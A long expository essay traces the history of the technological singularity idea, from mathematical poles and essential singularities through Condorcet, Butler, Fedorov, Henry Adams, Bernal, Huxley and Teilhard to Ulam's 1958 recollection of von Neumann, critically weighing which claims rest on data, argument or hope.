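# The technological singularity: where the idea came from, and why its early versions joined scientific forecast to religious hope

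## What "singularity" means in mathematics, physics and history

The technological singularity is a break in history that some writers expect accelerating technology, especially machines more intelligent than people, to cause. They say ordinary forecasting fails beyond that point. In the best-known version of the idea, machines surpass human intelligence, people merge with them, and death becomes optional.

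The phrase covers much more than that version. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity broadly, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, ranging from a general acceleration of technical change to progress that becomes infinite on a particular date. Part of the confusion comes from the word itself, which mathematicians and physicists used first, for several different things.

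### Poles and essential singularities

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The simplest important kind is a pole. The function 1/x has a pole at zero. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at 0.01 and 1,000 at 0.001, and it has no value at zero itself. *Lecture 9*, a set of university notes on complex analysis (Ustinovskiy, 2019), defines a pole as a point where the function's size grows past every bound as you approach it. Near a pole the function behaves like a constant divided by a power of the distance to it, so mathematicians know both where the function breaks down and how fast it grows nearby.

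An essential singularity is much worse behaved. The standard example is e^(1/x) at zero. As x approaches zero from the right, the function grows without bound (at x = 0.1 it is already about 22,000), and from the left it shrinks towards 0 (at x = −0.1 it is about 0.00005), so it has no limit there, finite or infinite. Complex numbers add a second, "imaginary" direction from which to approach zero. The function equals 1 at 1/(2πi), 1/(4πi), 1/(6πi) and so on, an infinite list of points that get ever closer to zero, and it takes every other value except 0 in the same way. By Picard's great theorem, which Ustinovskiy states without proof, a function takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception, in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small. Purdue University's *Zeros and singularities of analytic functions*, another set of course notes, calls the behaviour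 "chaotic".

If progress had a pole, a forecaster could name the date and the direction of travel. But near an essential singularity, a forecaster could not predict the outcome from the recent trend, because the outcome depends on the path of approach. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote of "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

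### The black hole and its horizon

Physicists add two more ideas, which popular writing tends to treat as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the structure of spacetime itself. No definition satisfies everyone, but the most widely accepted criterion is a path that ends, so that a traveller following it would "run out of world" after a finite time. Many physicists think such a breakdown is a defect in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and marks where the theory no longer describes what happens.

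The event horizon, which is distinct from the singularity, is the boundary of the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, so an outside observer cannot see past it. Suppose someone falls in and flashes a lamp at each tick of her watch. The outside observer receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never sees the one she sends as she crosses. She notices nothing unusual, and no measurement made on the spot could tell her that she had passed the horizon, whose position depends in part on what will fall into the hole later. By analogy, people who lived through a singularity in history might notice no special moment, even though nobody beforehand could have seen past it.

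The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who did most to attach the word "singularity" to superhuman machines, explained his choice in his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). He took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He jokingly added "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

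### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Other versions of the idea do involve infinity, and for these the kind of growth matters. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 1,024 after a century and about 10^30 after a thousand years, but it never becomes infinite.

The doubling time of hyperbolic growth keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5 and the one after that 2.5. The first four doublings end in years 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and each takes half the time remaining before year 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The curve is 20/(20 − t), where t is years since the start, and it has a pole at t = 20.

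| Year | Doubling every 10 years | Doublings that take 10, 5, 2.5 … years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |

For the first ten years, the curve that will run to infinity is the lower of the two. Anyone with rough measurements from that period would struggle to tell which curve they were on, so a forecast that depends on the answer is uncertain too.

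Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ produces both. Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its rate of growth, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more. Knowledge grows exponentially if φ is 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is even slightly above 1. (The curve in the table has φ = 2 and g = 1/20.) The equation that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next. He has the rate of exponential growth itself growing exponentially, but such a curve still has a finite value on every date.

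Some economists take the infinite result as a reason to rule out any φ above 1, since nobody can acquire infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg considers this inference hasty, because a formula can fit the present and the near future well and then fail before it reaches its impossible date, when something the model leaves out intervenes. He is right, but if the formula must fail before the date, the date is no longer a forecast of an event. At most it suggests that growth will have to change its character by then, without indicating how. The change could even be a slowdown. A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off under a ceiling. Its growth is fastest at the point where the slowing begins, and some writers have used "singularity" for exactly that point.

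In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) raises two further objections. He points out that many believers argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. He also notes that "exponential growth in intelligence" depends on the scale, since measuring intelligence by its logarithm turns the same curve into a straight line. The second objection has less force against hyperbolic growth, because the logarithm of 20/(20 − t) still goes to infinity at year 20. But hardly anyone defends the hyperbolic case literally, and Sandberg writes that "few, if any" consider infinite progress plausible.

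The nearest thing to a defence is a 1996 thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), which Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and machines as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, but the machines then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite. Chalmers accepts the arithmetic but rejects the infinity, because physical law limits how fast anything can compute. He thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect machines to go far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time.

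### Three claims under one name

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted the competing uses of "singularity" into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. His short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work.

The first school is accelerating change, and its best-known advocate is Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and came faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect the pace they grew up with to continue will therefore underestimate future change. The strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which let a forecaster predict when future inventions will arrive.

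Vinge represents the event horizon. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. The strong version says that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a superhuman mind would do one would have to be at least as clever. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer: whoever could foresee its moves could play as well as it does. (The illustration proves less than the strong claim needs. A spectator who cannot foresee a single move may still be confident of who will win.)

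The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so when a technology increases intelligence, the smarter minds design still smarter ones. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction in uranium, until the process reaches physical limits.

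Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any forecast beyond that point, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, since the new minds would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers.

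Even the core claims are independent of one another. Technology could keep accelerating for centuries through better tools and more researchers, without any mind exceeding the human level. Superhuman machines could also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start and eventually overtakes it. People would probably find this sudden, even though the rate of improvement never changed, because they notice differences in intelligence near their own level far more than differences below it. And an intelligence explosion could begin after a long stretch of flat or irregular progress, because it requires only the self-improvement loop.

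Walsh, for example, expected in 2016 that machines would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but thought a runaway improbable. One of his reasons uses the same kind of series as the hyperbolic curve, with the opposite result. If each generation of a self-improving machine gains only half as much as the one before, the machine can improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its original intelligence. Yudkowsky's 1996 sketch instead halves the waiting times and keeps the gains steady. Whether a runaway happens depends on which pattern machines follow, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

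None of the three schools, in its core or strong form, includes the claim that people will merge with machines or stop dying. The strong event horizon view even undermines such predictions, because it implies that nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman minds appear, including whether people will live forever in it.

### Millennialism and apocalyptic belief

The promise of endless life has led many observers to compare the singularity with religion. Yudkowsky lists this comparison as a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he names Apocalyptism and sums up, in a mocker's voice, as "geek religion". Scholars of religion use this vocabulary more carefully and without mockery.

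"Millennialism" and "millenarianism" come from the Latin for a thousand. Svenungsson's *Millenarianism* explains that in the narrow sense they refer to chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, in which the saints reign for a thousand years before the last judgment. In the broad sense they cover any expectation of imminent and radical betterment on Earth. Svenungsson warns that scholars differ so much that any exact definition is partly a matter of decision. A common thread is that salvation comes soon and to a whole group. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) reports that early studies also required salvation to be earthly. The historian of religion Catherine Wessinger later allowed for a heavenly salvation, or a mixture of both. Her definition also includes secular cases, such as movements that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Open Library's description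 of *The Oxford Handbook of Millennialism* adds that a superhuman agent brings about the salvation, with or without human help.

In this sense millennialism is the belief that the world will be transformed, collectively and totally, into a perfected state. Wessinger classifies its forms by how believers expect this to happen. Catastrophic millennialists believe the present order must be destroyed first. Progressive millennialists expect people to bring about the better world by their own work, usually under a divine plan. A further type, avertive millennialism, is the belief that catastrophe threatens but the right human response can prevent it.

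"Apocalyptic" is the narrower word, and it is closest in meaning to the catastrophic type. It describes the belief that a corrupt present will soon give way to a new world in which the faithful receive perfected bodies. The model is again Revelation, where the martyrs come back to life to reign with Christ and, a chapter later, death ends. A prediction that people will soon leave their failing bodies for better ones in a remade world fits this whole pattern, unlike a prediction that computers will get faster.

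A belief can fit this pattern and still be true. CenSAMM also applies the term to political movements, including strands of Marxism, and whether a revolution is coming remains a question about economics and politics. The comparison does give a reason to check whether each part of a prediction rests on data, argument or hope, and the same check applies to every claim in the idea's history.

Some claims about the singularity extend a measured trend, and a critic can ask what was measured, over how long, and why the trend should continue. Others rest on an argument and are only as good as its premises. Chalmers sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion in three steps. There will be human-level AI; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step with "absent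 defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, deliberate prevention or lack of interest. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails, as Walsh does when he doubts that human-level machines could readily improve their own learning methods.

A claim rests on hope when neither kind of support applies to it and people believe it because it is attractive. Chalmers's argument ends with very intelligent machines and does not cover what they will do. He lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results. He separately discusses uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, and asks whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Anyone who infers personal immortality from the intelligence explosion has to answer both questions and explain why the machines would offer to upload people.

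## Forerunners: endless progress, evolving machines and the end of death, 1795 to 1955

Believers in the singularity usually trace the idea to John von Neumann in the 1950s, as Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts. The hopes later attached to the idea are much older. Between 1795 and 1955, several writers predicted limitless progress, machines that overtake their makers, or an end to death, and one of them calculated a date. Some of these writers demonstrably influenced later authors, while others only had similar ideas.

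### Longer lives with no fixed limit

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his history of human progress while hiding from the revolutionary government. It appeared in 1795, the year after his death. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet turned from history to prediction. He argued that scientists can foresee events because natural laws stay constant, and he saw no reason why human development should be an exception. He added that a prediction deserves only as much confidence as the observations behind it allow.

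Condorcet's argument for lasting progress depends on a feedback loop. Discoveries improve teaching, because teachers learn to fit more truths into shorter proofs, and better teaching then speeds up discovery. As evidence, he said that a young man leaving school in his day could know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had. The loop has the same form as Sandberg's equation, in which existing knowledge helps people produce more of it, but Condorcet gave no growth rate and so no date.

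He then applied the idea of progress to the body. He expected people to live longer, healthier lives as medicine, food and housing improved and extreme poverty and extreme wealth disappeared. One day, he thought, people would die only from accidents or from the slow decay of their vital powers, and the time before that decay would have "no assignable limit". But he also wrote, "Certainly man will not become immortal".

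The two statements are compatible, and Condorcet explained how. A lifespan could rise for ever towards a ceiling without reaching it, as the series 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and so on never reaches 100. Or it could eventually pass any number, as it would if it grew by one year every century. He called both kinds of growth "indefinite" and admitted that nobody knew which applied to human life. Neither becomes infinite on any date, so *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) stretches the word "singularity" when it credits Condorcet with the first account of one in the human intellect. He described steady improvement with no break in it, and the paper offers no evidence that later writers on the singularity took anything from him.

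Condorcet had good reason to expect that people could prevent many diseases. But curing diseases lets more people reach old age without necessarily delaying old age itself. His only argument for that delay was an analogy with animal breeding. Since breeders improve domestic animals, he thought parents might pass on better bodies, and even minds that education had improved. However, breeders select among inherited differences, which does not make an animal's training hereditary.

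Condorcet was open about the comfort his forecast gave him. He closed the chapter with a philosopher for whom contemplating humanity's future is an "asylum", where the memory of his persecutors cannot follow him. Still, he promised less than readers of the old English translation may suppose. In a translator's note to Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), Keith Michael Baker warns that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in modern English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and he usually prefers words like "betterment". Condorcet also wrote, in a passage on the aim of the work, that progress could last only as long as the Earth does (from another translation, *Progress of the Human Mind*).

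### Machines as the next rulers

Condorcet expected people to improve, but Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became a novelist, described machines taking their place. Butler spent four years in New Zealand, where he obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on evolution and mechanisation in the nineteenth century. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius".

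Butler began with how fast machines had changed. People had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, while plants and animals had hardly altered. He explained the machines' change as a kind of evolution in which people take the place of natural selection by preserving the machines that serve them. As an equivalent of the fossil record, he pointed to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, which had shrunk to watches much as some modern vertebrates are smaller than their extinct relatives.

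Butler wrote that people were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would become for them what intellect is for people. "In the course of ages" people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat their human servants kindly, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. He saw that this dependence was the weak point in his analogy, because steam engines, unlike animals, do not reproduce. Machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought they would not become independent until the very remote future.

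People improve his machines one useful invention at a time, and nobody ever decides to hand over control. The danger comes from a long series of sensible choices, whereas in an intelligence explosion it comes from machines taking over the design work.

The letter is at least partly a joke, so it can't be read as a sincere forecast. Butler promised the machines a life without sin, shame or sorrow, much like the life promised to the saints in the Book of Revelation. He ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, they were slaves already. But to answer his argument about dependence, a critic would still have to show that people could give up their machines if they needed to.

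Butler's influence is documented. In a short note on the letter, Osborne reports that Butler reused it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Osborne also cites a 1997 book by George Dyson with the same title as the letter. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk when he predicted that machines would eventually take control.

### Raising the dead

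Condorcet expected longer lives for future generations. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and philosopher, thought that the dead also had a claim to more life. His "common task", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, was for future science to physically resurrect everyone who had ever died.

Fedorov believed that everyone owes life in return to their parents, who have died or will die. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, stress that he regarded resurrection as a collective duty of the living, whereas other Christians regarded it as an object of faith. In a passage that the Mormon Transhumanist Association quotes in *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, he also says that people are still "half-beings" and that the living cannot become immortal unless they resurrect the dead.

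Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian, but he changed one important part of the Christian promise. The Polish philosopher Dobieszewski distinguishes between two similar Russian words, *voskresenie*, the resurrection that God brings about for people, and *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead by people acting as God's instruments. Fedorov built his philosophy on *voskreshenie*. In Wessinger's classification, this makes him an almost pure case of progressive millennialism, in which human work brings about salvation under a divine plan.

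No trend or experiment supported Fedorov's plan. He imagined that scientists would gather the scattered particles of their ancestors and put them back together, but they would need to know how the particles had once fitted together, and decay destroys much of that information. The plan also raises the question Chalmers asks about uploading, whether the rebuilt person would be the one who died. The moral argument doesn't solve these problems. If people have a duty to do only what they are able to do, Fedorov had to show that resurrection was possible before he could call it a duty.

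Some of his contemporaries respected him all the same. Fedorov's *What Was Man Created For?* (1990), an English selection of his work, includes a letter in which Leo Tolstoy describes the plan as "not as crazy as it sounds", though he adds that he has never shared Fedorov's views. Interest in Fedorov grew again after the Cold War, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this renewed interest with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's collection of his sayings is another sign of it. The renewed interest is evidence that modern immortalists found an ancestor they liked, but not that Fedorov shaped the idea of the singularity as von Neumann, Good or Vinge described it.

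### Henry Adams dates the end of thought

Henry Adams, an American historian and great-grandson of President John Adams, calculated a date, which Condorcet, Butler and Fedorov had not done. In 1904 he used the world's coal output to measure the power available to people, and from its doubling rate he drew a general "law of acceleration". He opened *A Law of Acceleration* with the caution that "Images are not arguments", which also applies to what he did next.

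His second attempt was "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). In it Adams estimated that, by any scientific measure of power, society was a thousand times more active in 1900 than in 1800, and that its force had "doubled ten times over". That is one doubling every ten years, or ordinary exponential growth, which would not have given Adams a date to announce.

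Instead he turned to physics. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had worked out a rule for when different phases of a substance, such as ice, water and vapour, can exist together. Adams proposed that human thought is also a substance and passes suddenly from one phase to the next when it reaches a critical point. He kept volume as a variable but replaced pressure with attraction, meaning the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration.

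Gibbs's rule is F = C − P + 2, where C is the number of chemical components, P is the number of phases present, and F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can change independently without making a phase disappear. For liquid water alone, F is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so both temperature and pressure can vary. For ice, water and vapour together, F is 0, so all three can coexist at only one temperature and one pressure. The rule doesn't include time, so no one can use it to predict how long a phase will last, even if thought is a substance.

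Adams therefore needed a timetable from somewhere else. He first tried gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, and compared society to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the Sun, swung round it within hours and flew away again. The comparison failed because the comet accelerated far more slowly than society. He then turned to electricity, where he found another law of squares, which he said he adopted "for convenience". He supposed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, so the length of each phase is the square root of the length of the one before.

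The sequence depends on the dates of the Mechanical Phase, which Adams placed between 1600, around the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and 1900. Because it lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which he gave as about 17½, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about four years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the next two phases would last √400 = 20 and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

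Taking the square root of a length of time makes the answer depend on the unit. The square root of 300 years looks like 17.3 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. Here is Adams's calculation in four units, with the results converted back to years:

| Unit for the calculation | Religious Phase | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
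|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 300 years | 5 years | 0.6 years | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 300 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 300 years | 54.8 years | 23.4 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 300 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

There is no historical reason to count in years rather than months or centuries, since a year is just the time the Earth takes to go round the Sun. If Adams had counted in months, his rule would have had thought reach its limit more than three years before he finished the essay. The rule's one apparent success also depends on the choice of unit. Adams remarked that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought, and his 90,000 comes close. In months the same rule gives more than a million years, and in centuries it puts the start of the Religious Phase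 around the year 700, after the death of Muhammad.

Even in years, the rule doesn't produce an end. After the Ethereal Phase, the next square roots are about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. They keep shrinking but never fall below one year, so an endless series of them would take for ever. (The terms in Yudkowsky's series shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum.) Adams got his limit by stopping after the ether, which physicists then believed carried light but no longer believe exists. He reasoned that thought about the ether is pure mathematics, or thought about itself, and has nothing left to move on to. But his own list of physical phases continued past the ether to space and "hyper-space".

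The result also depends on the starting points. Adams considered ending the Mechanical Phase in 1870, when the dynamo came into use. With the same steps, the last phase would then have ended by 1891.

Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The phrase comes from a different calculation in the essay, about the speed of thought, in which Adams gives successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296, then squares 1,296 to get 1,679,616 for the twentieth century, which is still finite. He chose the 6 as an example, and if he had started with 1, every later value would also have been 1.

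It is hard to say how much of this Adams believed. He offered his guesses "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left the real formula to physicists. Burich (1987) emphasises Adams's love of paradox and thinks that historians have misread his mixture of science and history. Brooks Adams, who knew him best, wrote in the introduction to the 1919 volume that he was never sure how far Henry believed his own paradoxes, but that Henry was "intensely serious" in his philosophy. Adams was probably serious about the acceleration and the need for a physical theory of history, but much less attached to the year 1921.

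Adams suggested that thought might settle into an endless stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change from water to steam. Neither outcome offered rescue from death, and he certainly wasn't consoling himself. He comes closer than anyone before the 1950s to the later idea of an approaching limit, but Fisher and Severini list him as a forerunner whom most accounts of the movement overlook. On present evidence, his work resembles the later idea but was not a source for it.

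### Brains in machines, and a name for the hope

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal wrote that "there are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate", and that people had never learned to tell them apart. Bernal, a young Cambridge scientist and a Marxist, set out to separate them. He observed that the religious hope of paradise for the soul was giving way to hope for a perfect future of the species. He named the three parts of his forecast after the traditional enemies of the soul, with the world standing for matter, the flesh for the body and the devil for human psychology.

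Bernal was most confident in his predictions about the physical world. Physicists had made great discoveries in the previous 25 years and engineers had scarcely begun to use them, so he thought that prediction here was, at first, "almost a business of mathematics". He expected people to settle in space. Living there would also favour changes to the body, because a person without most of their body would need much less oxygen and food.

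Bernal's boldest proposals concerned the body, which he thought mainly serves the brain. Surgeons might therefore one day keep a brain alive in a rigid case, supply it with fluid, and connect its nerves to artificial senses and tools. If nerves could connect to machines, they could also connect to other brains. Several people could then share perceptions, memories and thoughts, forming a compound mind. As members died, new ones would replace them, so the mind as a whole could survive indefinitely.

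This is immortality for a group, since each member still dies and only the shared mind they belonged to survives. A newspaper reviewer of the time wrote in *The Man of the Future* that science would have "at last abolished his separate individuality". Someone who wants to go on living as the same person might reasonably refuse this kind of immortality.

Bernal admitted that the whole scheme "seems unbelievable" even where each part is plausible, since it would create "virtually a new species". He still gave it, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". He proposed to defend that estimate by examining causes already at work in his time, but it is a judgement, not a calculation. He also recognised its main weakness, which is that the forecast, including the odds of the most radical changes, depends on what people will want, and he thought psychology in 1929 was hardly more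 advanced than physics in Aristotle's time.

The novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's book in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*. The same entry says that science fiction writers drew on Bernal's ideas for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant of this small work". So a later story about brains in machines does not by itself prove that its writer had read him.

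Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first Director-General of UNESCO, gave the wider hope a name. In his essay "Transhumanism", Huxley (1957) argued that evolution had become a human responsibility. In *New Bottles for New Wine*, he compared humanity to someone suddenly made "managing director" of the business of evolution who can't refuse the job. He thought the species could transcend itself as a whole. In a passage reproduced in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Julian Huxley*, he defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". People would reach a new kind of existence, as different from the present one as the present one is from that of Peking man, an early human who lived hundreds of thousands of years ago.

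People do shape the future of life on Earth, but that doesn't mean they can steer evolution where they like, or that it has a destination. Huxley wrote of humanity's "real destiny" and thought the change would begin once enough people could say "I believe in transhumanism". He was open about his religious ambition. In *Human Evolution at the Crossroads*, a review of Huxley's later *Essays of a Humanist*, the geneticist Bodmer mentions Huxley's attempt to define "a new religion based on evolutionary humanism".

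Huxley's formula requires neither a brain in a case nor a merger with machines, and its phrase "man remaining man" is hard to reconcile with Bernal's new species. The later movement inherited the word "transhumanism", but much of its content came from elsewhere. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on the term, dates its modern sense to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of the late twentieth century.

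### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, agreed with Huxley that evolution had become conscious of itself in human beings, but disagreed about where it was going. His superiors in the Church refused to let him publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, and it appeared in 1955, a few months after he died.

Teilhard began with the fossil record. Over hundreds of millions of years some animals had developed larger and more complex nervous systems, and he inferred a general law that consciousness increases with complexity. Life had covered the Earth with a layer, the biosphere, and human beings had added a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. Because the Earth is round and its surface limited, a growing population can't keep spreading out. People press closer together, communicate more and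 increasingly think together. Teilhard expected this convergence to continue until all minds met in a single centre, the Omega Point.

So far this is an extrapolation, and critics have attacked it as one. Complexity has increased in some lines of descent, but most living things are still microbes, so a biologist can accept the fossil evidence and still deny that evolution as a whole has a direction. In 1961 the British biologist Peter Medawar published a hostile review accusing Teilhard of passing off obscure, poetic writing as science.

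Teilhard's argument also needs premises that fossil evidence can't support. He held that Omega must already exist outside time, and not simply be the last product of evolution, because something that did not yet exist couldn't draw minds towards it or save them from extinction. He thought it must also be a person, since only a person could unite people through love, and he identified it with Christ. He believed this union would make people more fully themselves, whereas Bernal's compound mind would dissolve their individuality. Without these Christian premises, the convergence he described might produce only a crowded, well-connected planet, and it would give no reason to expect anyone to survive death.

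Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the 1959 English translation, but said he could not follow Teilhard all the way in reconciling evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

The evidence that Teilhard influenced the singularity movement as a whole is weaker. Fisher and Severini, who draw on the American writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, find strong "resonances" with Teilhard but only a "possible" direct link. The American physicist Frank Tipler is a clearer case because he later adopted the name "Omega Point" for his own theory.

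## The word and the first equation, 1957 to 1960

In 1955, the year Teilhard's book appeared, the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann published an essay on the dangers of accelerating technology. He died in February 1957. The following year his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, published a memoir of him containing the sentence that gave the singularity its name. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted an equation to world population and found that the population it predicted reached infinity in 2026.

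### "One conversation"

Ulam's sentence appears among his memories of how von Neumann talked. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that his friend could discuss science for hours, delighted in gossip, and worried that civilisation might come to care less for abstract research. Ulam quoted him on this last point: "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease".

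In a famous sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation that centred on the ever faster progress of technology and on changes in how people live, which together made it seem that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour.

Ulam put the remark about science in quotation marks, but not the one about a singularity. He was summarising a conversation that he did not date, and he did not say who chose the word "singularity". Both men used the word routinely in their work, so von Neumann may well have said it, but the memoir doesn't prove that he did.

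The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam knew about von Neumann's work on computers and interest in the nervous system, and described both a few pages later without connecting them to the singularity. Anyone who cites the sentence as an early forecast of superhuman AI is reading that into it.

The sentence was already in Ulam's first draft, worded exactly as he later printed it. He sent that draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with a letter dated 30 December 1957. In the letter he said he had written "in haste" and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that he would not change a word (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

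Ulam may have used "essential" loosely. In the strict mathematical sense, it would mean that nobody could forecast the outcome from the trend. But on the next page he used another technical phrase that fits with it. Von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail, and Ulam thought this shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a well-behaved function from a small region, where its values are known, to a much larger one. The method can sometimes go round a singularity but never through it. Von Neumann forecast by extending the past, and that would stop working at a singularity in history.

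### The crisis von Neumann expected

Von Neumann (1955) gave his own account of accelerating technology in *Can we survive technology?*, an article in the American business magazine *Fortune*. He argued that the world was entering a crisis because the Earth had become too small for its technology.

The argument is that since the eighteenth century industry had brought cheaper energy, better control and faster communication, and people had mostly used these to do larger things in the same time rather than the same things in less time. They did so because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Armies, markets and states therefore spread over more and more territory. This expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology caused as long as there was room to spread, but by the middle of the twentieth century there was hardly any left.

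He saw the effect first in war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons and better aircraft then removed that exception. He expected existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

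He expected the crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980 and wrote that "nobody can say" how it would end. Ulam's sentence also contains acceleration, a limit, and an unknown state beyond it, so the essay is probably the best guide to what the two men had in mind. In the essay, however, the limit is the size of the globe. Teilhard also reasoned from the Earth's finite, round surface, but he expected people pressed together to unite in God, while von Neumann expected instability.

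In a later passage of the essay reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, von Neumann wrote that the only safeguard he could find was a long series of "small, correct decisions" made from day to day or year to year.

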